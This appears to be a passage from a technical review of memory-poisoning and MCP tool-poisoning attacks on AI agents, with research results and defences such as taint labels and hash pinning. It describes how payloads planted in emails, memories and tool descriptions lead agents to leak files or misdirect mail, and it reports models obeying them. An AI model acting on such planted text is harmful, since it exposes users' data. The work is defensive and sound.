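| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable history | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Long context | 100% | 60% | 35% |

Each figure comes from 20 cases, so the difference between 80% and 85% is a single case. The larger differences show that no design was safest for every model. GPT-5 mini resisted best with the explicit list, where the system prompt tells the model to save something when the user asks it to. With the same design, Gemini still saved the attacker's text. The GPT-5 results probably understate the danger to that model, because the researchers tuned no emails against it. All three models are older than the current leading ones.

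The success rate against Gemini varied with the content of the harmless sessions, but did not fall steadily as their number grew from zero to 100. When the researchers shuffled the 100 conversations 20 times, the attack on the long-context design always succeeded for 14 of the orders and succeeded much less often for the other six. A test that uses a single history could therefore make an assistant look much safer, or much more vulnerable, than it is.

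### How a poisoned note spreads

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) did find that poisoning weakens over time. The researchers joined tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark into sequences of 3 to 60 sessions that share one memory. The only attack was a payload added to one tool result in the first session. Depending on the setting, the attacker wanted the agent to send $10, send a particular message or recommend a particular hotel.

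They compared five memory systems, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A-MEM stores each session as a note and links it to related notes. Graphiti records facts about how people and things are related. Letta has a core memory that every session loads, plus searchable archives. Mem0 stores extracted facts, and Memora links its facts to the sessions they came from.

For the results in this table, all the tasks came from one setting, such as banking, and an optimising model had tuned the payload to each memory system. The last two columns give the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the share of sequences in which it did so at least once.

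| Memory system | Written to memory | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti saved some form of the payload every time, but its search often left the payload out because it returns facts about relations instead of the stored text. In Memora, a harmless fact that matches the request can bring the whole linked session into the context, including a payload that would not have matched by itself. Mem0's extraction step sometimes discarded the payload before it reached the memory.

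Tuning also changed when the attack took effect. Without tuning, the agent carried out the attacker's goal more often in the first session than in an average later task. Tuned payloads reversed this pattern in all five systems. In Mem0, for example, the agent carried out the goal in 9.7% of first sessions and 21.0% of later tasks. A security test that ended with the first session would miss most of the harm.

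The researchers distinguish persistence from propagation. In persistence, a later session retrieves the note that the program saved when the payload arrived. In propagation, the payload gets into other notes. Suppose Dana's assistant copies a contract to the false archive and then saves a record of it. The new note describes the copying as something the assistant normally does, and a later session can retrieve this note even if it doesn't retrieve the original.

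Before tuning, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained the payload included at least one such copy, depending on the memory system. After tuning, 37% to 63% did. Most retrievals with copies also included the original, but in Graphiti 17.5% of all retrievals that contained the payload returned only copies. Deleting the first bad note would not have helped in those cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating an instruction across several notes may also make it look like an established rule.

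A memory full of harmless material makes the attack harder. In another test, the researchers gave the agent about 48 old conversations before it encountered the payload, and mixed tasks from all four settings. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta, but it still succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences with Memora. An average sequence has about 21 tasks after the first, so a success rate of 5% per task still gives the attacker a good chance of succeeding at least once.

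In Piet and colleagues' test, the harmless sessions came after the attack and didn't cover the subject the payload was designed for, so few other memories competed with the payload when the user finally mentioned tax. Yang and colleagues' payload had to compete with existing memories. In their mixed sequences without old conversations, the share of tasks affected also fell over time for every system except Letta, whose core memory kept supplying the payload. Time alone therefore seems to offer little protection. The presence of genuine notes that are closer to the user's request matters more.

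### When the attacker has to send the requests

A rate limit has more effect when the attacker poisons a shared memory through their own account. Dong and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack called MINJA, short for Memory Injection Attack. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, describe it and retest it on an assistant that looks up hospital records. All the staff share its memory, which stores earlier questions with their answers as examples. The attack works roughly like this:

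1. The attacker, who has an ordinary staff account, asks about one patient and adds a claim that this patient's data is now under another patient's number.
2. The assistant looks up the other patient and saves the exchange as an example.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter version of the claim, so that the saved examples look more and more like ordinary questions.
4. A colleague asks about the first patient. The program retrieves the bad examples, and the model copies them and returns the wrong patient's data.

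In the original tests, the attacker got malicious records into memory more than 95% of the time, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Sunil and colleagues suspected these results depended on the memory being nearly empty. They tried 50 versions of the false claim on two models from 2024, with one pair of patients and one question.

| Memory before the attack | Examples retrieved | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
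|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Only two of the six genuine records concerned the patient in question, but they were enough to make the attack fail nearly every time when the program retrieved three examples. The program chose the records whose questions needed the fewest character changes to match the colleague's question. Genuine questions about the patient usually needed fewer changes than the bad ones, which also mentioned another patient's number. When the program retrieved more examples, it included the bad ones again.

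The retest is too small to show how a real hospital's assistant would behave. The researchers expect the attack to be much harder there, because the memory would hold far more records and the attacker would need many more queries, which might attract attention. They describe their attacker as "limited only by rate limits".

Suppose an attacker needs 200 queries to corrupt the answers about one patient. The example bucket would allow that in 19 minutes. A quota of 50 questions a day would make it take four days, and doing the same for 50 patients would take 200 days. But it isn't clear that sending more queries would work. Doubling the attack queries from two to four made no significant difference in the retest, because extra examples that mention the wrong patient are no closer to the colleague's question. If two well-written queries are enough, neither limit would stop the attack.

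The limit works only because the attacker has to use the hospital's assistant. In the attacks through documents and emails, the victim's own request causes the assistant to write the memory.

### Poisoned memories in real products

Researchers have poisoned the memories of several widely used assistants. Piet and colleagues list SpAIware, an attack by Johann Rehberger and Manuel Herrador, among demonstrations that private data can be stolen through ChatGPT's persistent memory, and cite similar attacks on Google's Gemini. They say most such demonstrations were proofs of concept that companies soon patched. These demonstrations are evidence that memory poisoning works on real products, but not that criminals have used it.

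Companies may have a financial reason to use a milder version. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers published a report on "AI recommendation poisoning", the manipulation of an assistant's memory for profit. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the report as evidence that memory poisoning is practical in realistic settings. For example, a paper seller's web page might lead Dana's assistant to save a note that she prefers the seller's brand. When she asks for quotes a month later, the assistant puts that seller first.

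Pulipaka and colleagues' tests suggest that this would often work. Commercial goals were among the easiest to get into memory. Once stored, a false preference for a product or brand influenced 20% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 51% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though half the conversations were about something else. The user has little reason to question a plausible recommendation. Since the assistant only answers a question, limits on sending email or making payments would not prevent the harm.

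## Controlling what enters memory, and removing what should not be there

A poisoned note does harm only if the program saves it, a later session retrieves it and the agent acts on it, so a defender can stop the attack at any of these steps. Piet and colleagues tested four simple rules on their simulated email assistant, each enforced by the program around the model. They used their automated search to generate new attack emails against each rule.

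### Limiting what the assistant may save

One rule is to save only what the user typed. Before saving, the program discards the assistant's answers and all tool results, so the stranger's email to Dana never reaches memory. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this cut the attack's success rate after 100 harmless sessions from 80–100% to 5–10%, depending on the memory design. With GPT-5 mini, no attack succeeded. The rule doesn't work with an explicit list, because the model writes each note itself and a hijacked model can present the attacker's words as Dana's. It also doesn't protect Dana if she pastes the stranger's text into the chat.

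Another rule blocks all memory writes for the rest of a session once the assistant has read the inbox. This works with every memory design, as at most 5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and none against GPT-5 mini. The 5% is a single case, no more than when Gemini had no memory. The attacker's email was still in the inbox, so the assistant may have read it again.

### Telling the model what not to save

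Pulipaka and colleagues let the model keep choosing what to save but changed its instructions. They tried a plain instruction not to form memories from outside content, and a longer version that an automated search had refined against attacks. They also tried spotlighting, which put tags around outside content and added a strict reminder, both on its own and combined with the plain instruction. They then reran their payload search against each defended prompt to produce adaptive attacks.

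The table shows how often each model saved a false preference or personal detail through its memory tool. Where a cell has two figures, the one on the right is for the adaptive attack.

| Model | No defence | Refined instruction | Plain instruction and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0%, 2.6% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
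| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

The refined instruction stopped nearly every attack until the attack was adapted to it. The adapted attack regained most of its earlier success on Kimi and about a quarter (25.2%) on DeepSeek, although the paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek. For false memories meant to change an agent's actions, the success rate on Kimi rose from 2.5% to 37.5%. The best wording also depends on the model. The plain instruction alone stopped every attack on Gemini, but GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the false preferences and personal details.

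On DeepSeek, the adaptive attack did worse than the original against spotlighting, so the search had not found the best available payload. A low figure in the table therefore doesn't show that a stronger attacker would fail. Nasr and colleagues' search, for example, beat spotlighting nearly every time.

The models still saved what users directly asked them to save under both the plain and the refined instruction. A harder case is Dana asking her assistant to remember the delivery times in a supplier's email, because she wants only that part of the email saved.

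Pulipaka and colleagues also tested scanners that read a document before the assistant does and try to remove the payload. The best scanner, a small open model named Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating payloads, but that score doesn't measure the share of false memories that would still get through.

### Judging each entry before it is saved

A program can also inspect what it is about to save. Ordinary injection filters are poorly suited to this because a memory payload need not contain an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network guide which says that re-entering a password at a certain website is standard procedure. The best of the four filters tested was PromptArmor, which uses a large language model. It caught 84.4% of payloads with recognisable signs of an attack, such as explicit commands or heavy repetition,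 but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its overall catch rate only from 38.3% to 47.7%.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found an even larger gap. Their version of PromptArmor detected 85% of payloads phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests.

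An agent's rule for what is worth saving also affects how many false facts enter its memory. Dash and colleagues attacked two open agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same model. Hermes, which saves more freely, saved 64.5% of the false facts, compared with 8.3% for OpenClaw.

Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, which scores each candidate entry before the program saves it. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, a language model gives four scores between 0 and 1: *u* for future usefulness, *r* for reliability, *o* for how identifiable and trusted the source is, and *t* for type, where an instruction scores 1 and a fact 0. Ordinary code then calculates

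usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r* and vulnerability = *t*(1 − *o*),

and saves the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6.

A stranger's instruction to copy contracts to an outside archive has *t* = 1 and *o* = 0.2, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and the program rejects it. A false bank account from the same stranger counts as a fact, so its vulnerability is 0 whatever its source. If the model rates it essential but completely unreliable, its usefulness is still 0.6, and the program saves it. That probably helps explain why this level still let in at least 70% of the factual or politely worded payloads with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

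The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the entry contradicts existing memories. It rejects outright any entry that could harmfully change the agent's behaviour. A second model call then looks for signs that the payload has hijacked the judge. This level let in an average of 15% of payloads with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the checklist poorly.

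### When harmless entries combine

Checking memory entries one at a time misses harm that arises only when several are combined. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who mentions on separate occasions that a company has two environments for running its software, that the new one is faster, and that the new one is at a certain address. Each remark is plausible, but an agent that later retrieves all three may send the company's software to the attacker's server.

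The benchmark has 1,227 cases in three groups: a single harmful entry, several entries that are harmful together, and an entry that stays harmless until a particular situation arises, such as preparing the month-end report. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, averaged across ten models.

| Defence | Single entry | Several entries | Delayed trigger |
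|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each entry before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combination of checks at saving and retrieval | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped 89% of the successful attacks that used a single entry, but only 56% of those that used several. If a check lets through 95% of entries that look harmless, all three remarks about the software will pass 86% of the time.

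An attack split across several entries can fail at retrieval, because the agent must find every piece. Averaged over the defences that act before saving, the agent saved all the pieces but failed to retrieve them together in 38.6% of the cases with several entries. When it did retrieve them together, they caused the harm 83.6% of the time. Pushing one piece out of the results breaks the attack, which is probably why ranking by source reliability did best of the single methods in these cases and almost nothing in others.

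Gao and colleagues used fixed cases, so an attacker who studied the defences would do better. Even so, checking memories before saving them prevented more than half the harm in every group. These checks are worth having, but a program also needs to examine memories together.

The program can't examine every combination of notes in advance, since a memory with 60 notes contains 34,220 possible groups of three. But it can examine the few notes it has just retrieved for a request, because only those will be in the context together.

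### Checking memories at retrieval

A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and treats a memory as suspect if its reasoning differs from the rest. For example, an assistant might have ten saved records of how it handled past invoices. In nine it checked the account number against the contract, and in one it skipped the check because the invoice was urgent. That record might pass inspection on its own, but comparing it with the other nine shows that it is unusual.

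Piet and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced attack success by over 95%. Torres and colleagues object that the method doesn't suit factual memories, because a bank account number contains no reasoning to compare. The method also needs genuine memories to be in the majority. Poisoned notes can produce copies, as happened in the MemoryDojo tests, and several copies that agree could make the genuine note look like the exception.

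AM-Sentry's own check at retrieval doesn't need a majority. A language model drops a retrieved memory if it is irrelevant to the request, contradicts trusted information, or contains an instruction or an unverifiable claim from an untrusted source. With this screen and the strictest checklist together, fewer than 12% of attacks on average changed the agent's behaviour with three of the models, and 20% did with Llama, compared with an average of about 60% without a defence. The agents lost little usefulness in a simulated working week. But Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and didn't test an attacker who knew the defence. Such an attacker would probably succeed more often, because both checks rely on language models as judges.

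Piet and colleagues' third rule has the program limit each entry to 80 characters, which makes it harder to retrieve a payload in one piece. In a searchable history, the part that matches a tax question may then be in a different entry from the instruction to send an email. The limit reduced the attack's success rate with Gemini from 85% to 30% for searchable histories and from 80% to 20% for extracted facts. With an explicit list, the rate stayed at 85% because a short enough payload fits within the limit.

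### Blocking the action

Their last rule accepts that the agent may save and retrieve a payload, and stops the agent from sending anything afterwards. It is a simple form of information-flow control, with one taint label that persists from session to session:

1. Each session starts untainted.
2. The session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends.
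3. Anything the assistant saves gets the session's current label.
4. In a tainted session, the program refuses to send, reply to or forward any email.

This provably works because the stranger's payload can enter memory only after the assistant has read the stranger's email, so the saved note is tainted. The note can influence a later session only if the program retrieves it, and retrieving it taints that session. The program then blocks the outgoing email. No attack succeeded with either model or any memory design.

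The guarantee covers only the tools on the program's lists. If the assistant gains a tool that opens web pages, the developer has to treat it as both a source of untrusted text and a way to send data out. As in FIDES, when the memory system merges tainted and untainted facts, the result has to be marked as tainted. The rule also does not stop Dana from paying a false account number herself.

Taint can also spread until it covers most of the memory. If 5% of notes are tainted and each session loads ten at random, about 40% of sessions will load at least one tainted note, and everything those sessions save will be tainted too. Dana could clear a label by reviewing the note, but she would need to know whether the note was true.

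### Which tasks each rule breaks

Piet and colleagues measured how much the rules lower performance on seven kinds of task. The table gives Gemini's success rates with a searchable history and no attack.

| Task | No rule | User's words only | No writes after inbox | Short entries | Taint labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
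| Recall what the user said after an inbox check | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Recall something after a very long history | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Send a reply that the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using a note from a session that read the inbox | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Reply using a note from an earlier trusted session | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
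| **Arithmetic mean** | 99 | 89 | 71 | 89 | 71 |
| **Harmonic mean** | 99 | 70 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| **Attack success** | 85% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean adds the seven rates and divides by seven. A mean of 71 for taint labels might suggest an assistant that is somewhat worse at everything, when in fact it does five tasks about as well as before and always fails at two. The harmonic mean is

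7 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₇),

where each *x* is one task's success rate. As any rate approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the mean falls to zero, however good the other rates are. The difference is visible in milder cases too. Saving only the user's words and shortening entries have the same arithmetic mean, 89. But saving only the user's words puts nearly all the loss on one task, so its harmonic mean is 70 instead of 88.

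A harmonic mean of zero doesn't show which task failed or whether the rule caused the failure. With the long-context design, Gemini scored zero even without a rule, because it always failed to recall information after a very long history. Whether a broken task matters depends on the user. For example, Dana loses almost nothing from taint labels if she writes all her own emails.

The 71 for taint labels may also be too high. The researchers expected the rule to block replies that use a note from a trusted session, since the assistant normally has to read an email before answering it. But those tasks succeeded every time, perhaps because the assistant could complete them without opening the inbox.

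The losses were similar or larger in the other setups. With Gemini, the rules lowered the arithmetic mean from 94 to between 65 and 79 for extracted facts, and from 74 to between 51 and 59 for an explicit list. With GPT-5 mini and a searchable history, the arithmetic means were within five points of Gemini's.

### Cleaning up after an attack

Suppose Dana looks through her sent mail and finds that a contract went to an outside archive three weeks after the stranger's email arrived. Deleting the note about the archive is the obvious response, but the assistant may have written other notes under its influence. A fuller clean-up would go like this:

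1. **Contain it.** The operator turns off the assistant's ability to send mail and save notes, and keeps a copy of the memory as it stands.
2. **Trace the note.** Its provenance record should show which session saved it, when, and which emails and documents were in the context.
3. **Find derived entries.** The operator lists everything that the assistant saved in sessions that had loaded the note, then everything from sessions that had loaded any of those entries, and so on until the list stops growing.
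4. **Delete or quarantine.** The operator deletes the original and moves the others where the assistant can't retrieve them, until someone has checked them.
5. **Remove the source.** If the stranger's email stays in the inbox, the assistant can read it and save the note again.
6. **Test the result.** The operator repeats the requests that set off the attack, using fake accounts.

Tracing is still needed after searching the memory for the stranger's address, because a derived note may mention only "the usual archive". Derived entries can also be procedures, such as the skills that Hermes saves from completed tasks and revises with use. Dash and colleagues warn that later steps in a skill may come to depend on a poisoned step, so an operator may have to rebuild the whole skill.

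The trace will include many harmless notes. If 20 sessions loaded the bad note and each saved two others, the operator has 40 notes to check, plus any that those influenced. The bad note may have shaped any of them, so quarantine is safer than deleting all 40 or keeping those that look harmless. Dash and colleagues recommend provenance records, quarantine and monitoring of saved entries, but did not test these measures.

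The operator can avoid searching for copies of the payload by rolling the memory back to a snapshot taken before the stranger's email arrived. This removes every copy at once, but it also deletes three weeks of genuine notes. The program can recover some of these by reprocessing what Dana typed during that time. Rollback works only if a clean snapshot still exists. If the operator keeps snapshots for 14 days and the payload lay unused for 21, every remaining snapshot contains it.

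Removing planted entries usually corrects the answers they corrupted, though not always. When Gao and colleagues took these entries out of what the agent retrieved, between 88.9% and 95.7% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the type of attack. However, they knew exactly which entries to remove, and an operator won't.

In the final test, the operator should therefore run the same requests on the saved copy of the poisoned memory too. If that copy no longer misbehaves either, a good result from the cleaned memory doesn't show that the cleaning worked. If the poisoned copy misbehaves with probability *h* on each run, the chance of *n* good runs in a row when the cleaning changed nothing is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At GPT-5.5's rates for agents, 79% with related requests and 13% with unrelated ones, getting that chance below 5% takes two good runs with related requests or 22 with unrelated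 ones. For a delayed payload, the test also has to recreate the trigger, such as the month-end report.

None of this recovers the contract that has already left the company, or corrects documents the assistant wrote while relying on the false note.

### What users can inspect

Users of ChatGPT and Claude can check their lists of saved memories for unfamiliar addresses, standing instructions and preferences they never expressed. A false preference for a brand is much harder to notice than an instruction to forward mail. Deleting a saved memory may not delete the conversation that produced it if the product also keeps a searchable history, which users often can't inspect.

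Reading a note also doesn't reveal which email it came from. Dash and colleagues find no robust way of tracking provenance in current agents, although a developer could use the history Mem0 keeps of how its facts arose and changed. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt when a session starts, so a user who deletes a note should also end any session that has already loaded it.

### Would a cap on memory writes help?

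MITRE recommends limiting how often an agent may update its notes. A token bucket might hold five permits and gain five a day, with each saved note using one. The stranger's payload uses one permit and the three remarks about the software use three, so both attacks fit within the first day's allowance. A cap would stop a cruder attack such as Zombie Agents, which Torres and colleagues say depends on an agent saving the same payload hundreds of times. Deleting duplicates would also stop that attack, without limiting genuine notes.

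A cap is more useful for limiting how far a poisoned note can spread. Over three weeks, the assistant could save at most 5 + 21 × 5 = 110 notes, so an operator would have no more than 110 copies to check. But an attacker can use the cap against Dana by sending an email that prompts the assistant to save five trivial notes. The assistant could not then save anything she asked it to remember until it gained another permit.

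Separate buckets for Dana's own requests and for notes drawn from outside text would prevent this. Setting the outside bucket to zero would keep the stranger's note out of memory, but the assistant could then remember the supplier's delivery times only if Dana approved saving them.

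## Malicious tool descriptions and how to check them

Strangers' text can enter the context through a tool's description even when it is kept out of memory. The outside firm that runs Dana's parcel tracker wrote the tool's description, and the program loads it in every session. If the firm turns malicious, or an intruder takes over its server, a few sentences added to the description can reach the assistant every time it loads.

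### How a description gets into the context

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tools, sets out how a client (the program around the model) communicates with each tool server:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool. This includes a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that sets out the inputs a call needs. It can also include annotations, which are the server's own claims about how the tool behaves.
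3. The client adds the definitions from all its servers to the context, and the model reads them along with Dana's question.
4. If the model requests a tool, the client sends the inputs to the server and adds the result to the context.

The model reads every description before it chooses a tool, so a hostile description can change how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the tool described.

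A tool description is always in the context, so *q*₁, the chance that the agent reads the text, is 1, whereas a stranger's email enters the context only if a search finds it. Suppose a poisoned description has a 1% chance of causing harm in each session. If Dana runs one session a day for 250 working days and the sessions are independent, the chance of harm at least once in the year is 92%.

Clients used to open each connection with a handshake that settled the protocol version and what each side supported before requesting the list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 version removed the handshake, so a client can request the list directly. The server must also suggest how long the client may reuse its copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The tool descriptions may have changed each time the client refreshes its copy.

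### Four attacks from one server

The parcel firm's server could attack Dana's assistant in four ways.

| Attack | What the server does | Must the model call the server's tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | Puts an instruction in the description, such as to read a private file before any other task | No |
| Changed description, or "rug pull" | Offers a harmless description until Dana approves the tool, then adds the instruction | No |
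| Imitation or redirection, often called shadowing | Offers a copy of the company's email tool, or adds a false rule about how to use the real one | Only for the copy |
| Hostile result | Keeps the description harmless but returns a delivery status that contains an instruction | Yes |

A hostile result is ordinary indirect injection, and the defences against hostile emails apply to it too.

Imitation is possible because tool names only need to be unique within one server, so two servers can offer tools with the same name. The specification advises clients to tell them apart, for instance by prefixing each tool's name with a server identifier. It warns against using the name a server gives itself as this identifier, because another server may use the same one.

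### The first demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, named the tool poisoning attack and also described changed tool descriptions and shadowing. The company, which develops security software for agents, demonstrated the attacks on the coding agent Cursor.

In one test, the researchers connected Cursor to a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two private files, pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, and not mention this to the user. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor sent the server a private key for logging in to remote computers and a configuration file of a kind that often holds passwords for other tool servers.

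The attack needed only one approval from the user. Cursor asked them to confirm the tool call, but even the expanded dialog did not show the key among the inputs, so the user thought they were approving an addition.

In another test, the researchers connected Cursor to the malicious server and to a trusted server with an email tool. They falsely claimed in the adding tool's description that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The malicious server had no permission to send email, but the agent did, which makes the agent another confused deputy. Willison made the same connection in his early commentary on MCP.

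These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would. In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team published a walkthrough of an attack through MCP tools (Microsoft, 2026). TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* explains that the agent in such an attack has approval to act and sends the data out through a normal-looking tool call. Microsoft's walkthrough describes an attack pattern, so it isn't evidence that criminals have used it.

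### MCPTox

In *MCPTox* (August 2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues made the first large measurement of tool poisoning. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and used language models to help write poisoned tools to go with them. They report 1,348 test cases, although their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

In each case, the model received the definitions of a real server's tools, one poisoned definition and an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model requested one of the legitimate tools to carry out the harmful action. The poisoned tool never ran. Because the results are based on the calls the model requested, they measure *q*₂, the chance that the model obeys, and exclude any later check that might block the call.

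The table shows results for some of the 20 settings tested.

| Model | Reasoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | On | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Off | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 23.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 34.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Off | 14.9% |

The attack success rate averaged 36.5% over all 20 settings. More capable models often did worse, which the researchers attribute to their being better at following instructions. Across four sizes of Qwen3, the average was 44.5% with reasoning and 15.0% without. A model with a low rate may therefore have failed to follow the attacker's instruction rather than recognised the attack.

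Models rarely refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the hostile text. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failed attack because it isn't stealthy, but a real attacker might still receive private data in the inputs to that call.

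Attacks that changed one input of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at a rate of 46.7%. They may be harder to notice because the model still uses the tool the user expects.

Payloads written for tool results almost never worked when placed in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, payloads from an older benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for those in MCPTox. The older payloads contained only a harmful command, while those in MCPTox also specified when to act and gave a plausible reason. A company that tests its tool descriptions with ordinary injection payloads could therefore see almost none succeed and still be vulnerable to payloads like those in MCPTox.

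### Newer results

All the models in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026) tested 18 models in 12 frameworks (software kits for building agents) against 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. The researchers actually ran the tools and used a test server to check whether secrets arrived.

They report an attack success rate of 22.9%, or 2,113 successes. That is 21.7% of 9,720, so the percentage may leave out some runs. The successes differ in how far the attack got:

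| Evidence of success | Share of successes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a call to the attacker's tool | 64.9% | 1,371 |
| The agent contacted the attacker's server | 23.0% | 486 |
| A secret reached the attacker's server | 12.1% | 256 |

Confirmed theft of a secret therefore occurred in about 2.6% of all combinations. This rate is lower than in MCPTox, but the tests define success differently and the newer one also includes hostile text in schemas and tool results, so the difference doesn't show that models have improved.

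Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway, so a warning in the model's output cannot replace a program that blocks the call. The researchers read the code of all 12 frameworks and found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning.

### Seven clients compared

The client can add protection that the model lacks. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven clients in November 2025. It used poisoned tool descriptions to try to make the agent read private files, log the user's activity, show a link with a hidden destination, or download and run a script. "Partial" means the attack ran with warnings or limits.

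| Client | Private files | Logging | Deceptive link | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

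Cursor failed every test, seven months after Invariant Labs' warning. Huang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the clients ran on different models. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none was unsafe in any test.

Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions before passing them to the model, and many of the safe results came from the model refusing to act. A company that changes the model behind its client could therefore lose protection it thought the client provided. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers could not create a disguised link.

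### Showing the whole description

A client can show a tool's full definition before anyone approves it. Invariant Labs recommends making clear which parts the user normally sees and which only the model sees. The client should include the schema, because the model reads that too, and reveal any invisible characters.

Showing the text helps only if people can read it easily. Huang and colleagues found that the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline contained all of a tool call's inputs, but users had to scroll sideways to see long ones. An attacker can put stolen data in the off-screen part of an input, where most users won't look.

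Dana also shouldn't be the one to check the text if her assistant has 200 tools. Someone in her company's IT department could read each definition once and approve it for everyone. The reviewer would look for instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose, such as an instruction about contracts in a parcel tracker's description.

### Pinning the approved version

Approval covers only the text that the server offered at the time. To detect later changes, Invariant Labs recommends pinning a tool by a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing even a comma gives an unrelated fingerprint. A client could use one like this:

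1. It collects the tool's complete definition, including the name, description, schema and annotations.
2. It puts the definition in a standard form, for instance with the fields in alphabetical order, so that mere reordering doesn't change the fingerprint.
3. It computes the hash and saves it with the approved text.
4. Whenever it fetches the list of tools, it computes the hash again and compares the two.
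5. If they match, it loads the tool. Otherwise it withholds the tool, shows the old and new definitions side by side, and asks for approval again.

The parcel tracker might produce the following record. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Date | Description from the server | Hash | Client's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Gives the delivery status for a tracking number | 4f9a… | Asks for approval and saves the hash |
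| 2 March | The same | 4f9a… | Loads the tool |
| 9 April | The same, with an added instruction to include the newest contract in every lookup | c07e… | Withholds the tool and shows the addition |

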